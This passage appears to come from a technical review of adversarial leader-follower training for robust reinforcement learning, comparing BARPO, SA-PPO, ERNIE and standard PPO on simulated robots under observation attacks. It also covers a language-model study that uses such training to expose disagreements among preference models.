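Adding the standard PPO objective to worst-case training is a simpler way to escape a poor stationary point. By itself, this raised the undisturbed return by 76% to 254%, at least as much as BARPO did on three of the four robots and almost as much on the fourth, the walker. On a simulated humanoid, it raised the return from 551 to 6,035, close to the 6,177 that BARPO reached without standard training. It improved robustness much less. The return under the most damaging attack nearly doubled on the walker, but it rose by only 13% on the hopper, barely changed on the half-cheetah and fell by 28% on the ant.

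When both methods included standard training, switching the follower from minimising return to maximising divergence raised the return under the most damaging attack by 19% on the hopper, 8% on the walker, 193% on the half-cheetah and 138% on the ant. This comparison is the study's best evidence for the divergence objective, because the protagonist's problem is otherwise the same.

The follower's objective is only part of the explanation. SA-PPO, an older method, penalises the same divergence, much as ERNIE does but without the correction term. Its protagonist maximises its undisturbed return while trying to keep the divergence small, whereas BARPO's tries to earn a high return despite the perturbation. Under the most damaging attack, BARPO beat SA-PPO by 4% on the hopper, 171% on the walker, 120% on the half-cheetah and 20% on the ant. Reducing the policy's sensitivity everywhere is evidently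 less useful than reducing it where it lowers return.

Some trade-off also remains between performance with and without an attack. When Li and colleagues reduced the weight on the perturbed objective from 1 to 0.1, the ant's undisturbed return rose from 5,024 to 5,596, but its return under attack fell from 2,825 to 439. The theory that the two goals coincide assumes that perturbations never change the best action, which a fixed limit on their size does not ensure.

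### The correction term that BARPO leaves out

BARPO has a leader and a follower, but its protagonist does not anticipate how the adversary will respond to its updates. The program computes the perturbation δ, treats it as fixed and updates θ by the ordinary gradient. BARPO's gains therefore come from its players' objectives, whereas part of ERNIE's gains come from anticipation, according to its ablation.

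ERNIE also computes the correction term while BARPO omits it, although theory would suggest the reverse. In ERNIE, the term would vanish if the follower had finished optimising. BARPO's follower does not minimise the protagonist's return, so the term generally remains even when δ is an exact best response, and the usual reason for omitting it, that the game is zero-sum, does not apply. Li and colleagues omit it to reduce the computation needed for each update and list this among the method's limitations.

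Restoring the term may not help. Suppose a policy has two outputs, θ₁o₁, which affects the return, and θ₂o₂, which does not. A follower that maximises divergence uses its whole perturbation budget on the observation with the larger weight. With θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 1, it perturbs o₁ and lowers the return. If the protagonist raises θ₂ to 3, the follower perturbs o₂ instead and the return does not fall, but the policy is still as vulnerable to an attacker that targets the return.

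A protagonist that differentiated through the follower's ascent steps could learn to build such decoys, but one that treats δ as fixed has no incentive to, because θ₂ has no direct effect on its return. A leader could exploit a regret-maximising adversary in a similar way. Training BARPO with and without the term, then attacking both versions with return-minimising adversaries, would show whether omitting the term lowers return under attack.

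### A language-model example

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) applies leader-follower training to language models to look for errors in preference models, which predict which of two responses people would prefer. The leader writes a response to a prompt. The follower reads it and writes an alternative, chosen to make five preference models disagree about which is better. The leader tries to write responses that limit how much disagreement the follower can cause.

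The follower learns faster than the leader, and the leader's update has no correction term. Here the zero-sum argument does support leaving it out. Formenti and colleagues prove that the players converge to the game's only equilibrium in a simplified version with finitely many responses and penalties that keep both players near their starting policies. With actual language models, training was often unstable until the researchers started both players at the same learning rate and gradually increased the follower's speed relative to the leader's.

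In a side experiment, another language model judged the leader's responses against those of a model trained by Nash learning from human feedback, which treats preference learning as a simultaneous game. The judge preferred the leader's responses 54.89% of the time. The two models differ in their training objectives as well as the order of moves, since the Nash model is trained to write preferred responses and the leader is trained to avoid disagreement. When the opponent was a leader trained on preferences in another leader-follower game, the judge preferred the original leader's responses 50.70% of the time, which is close to a tie.
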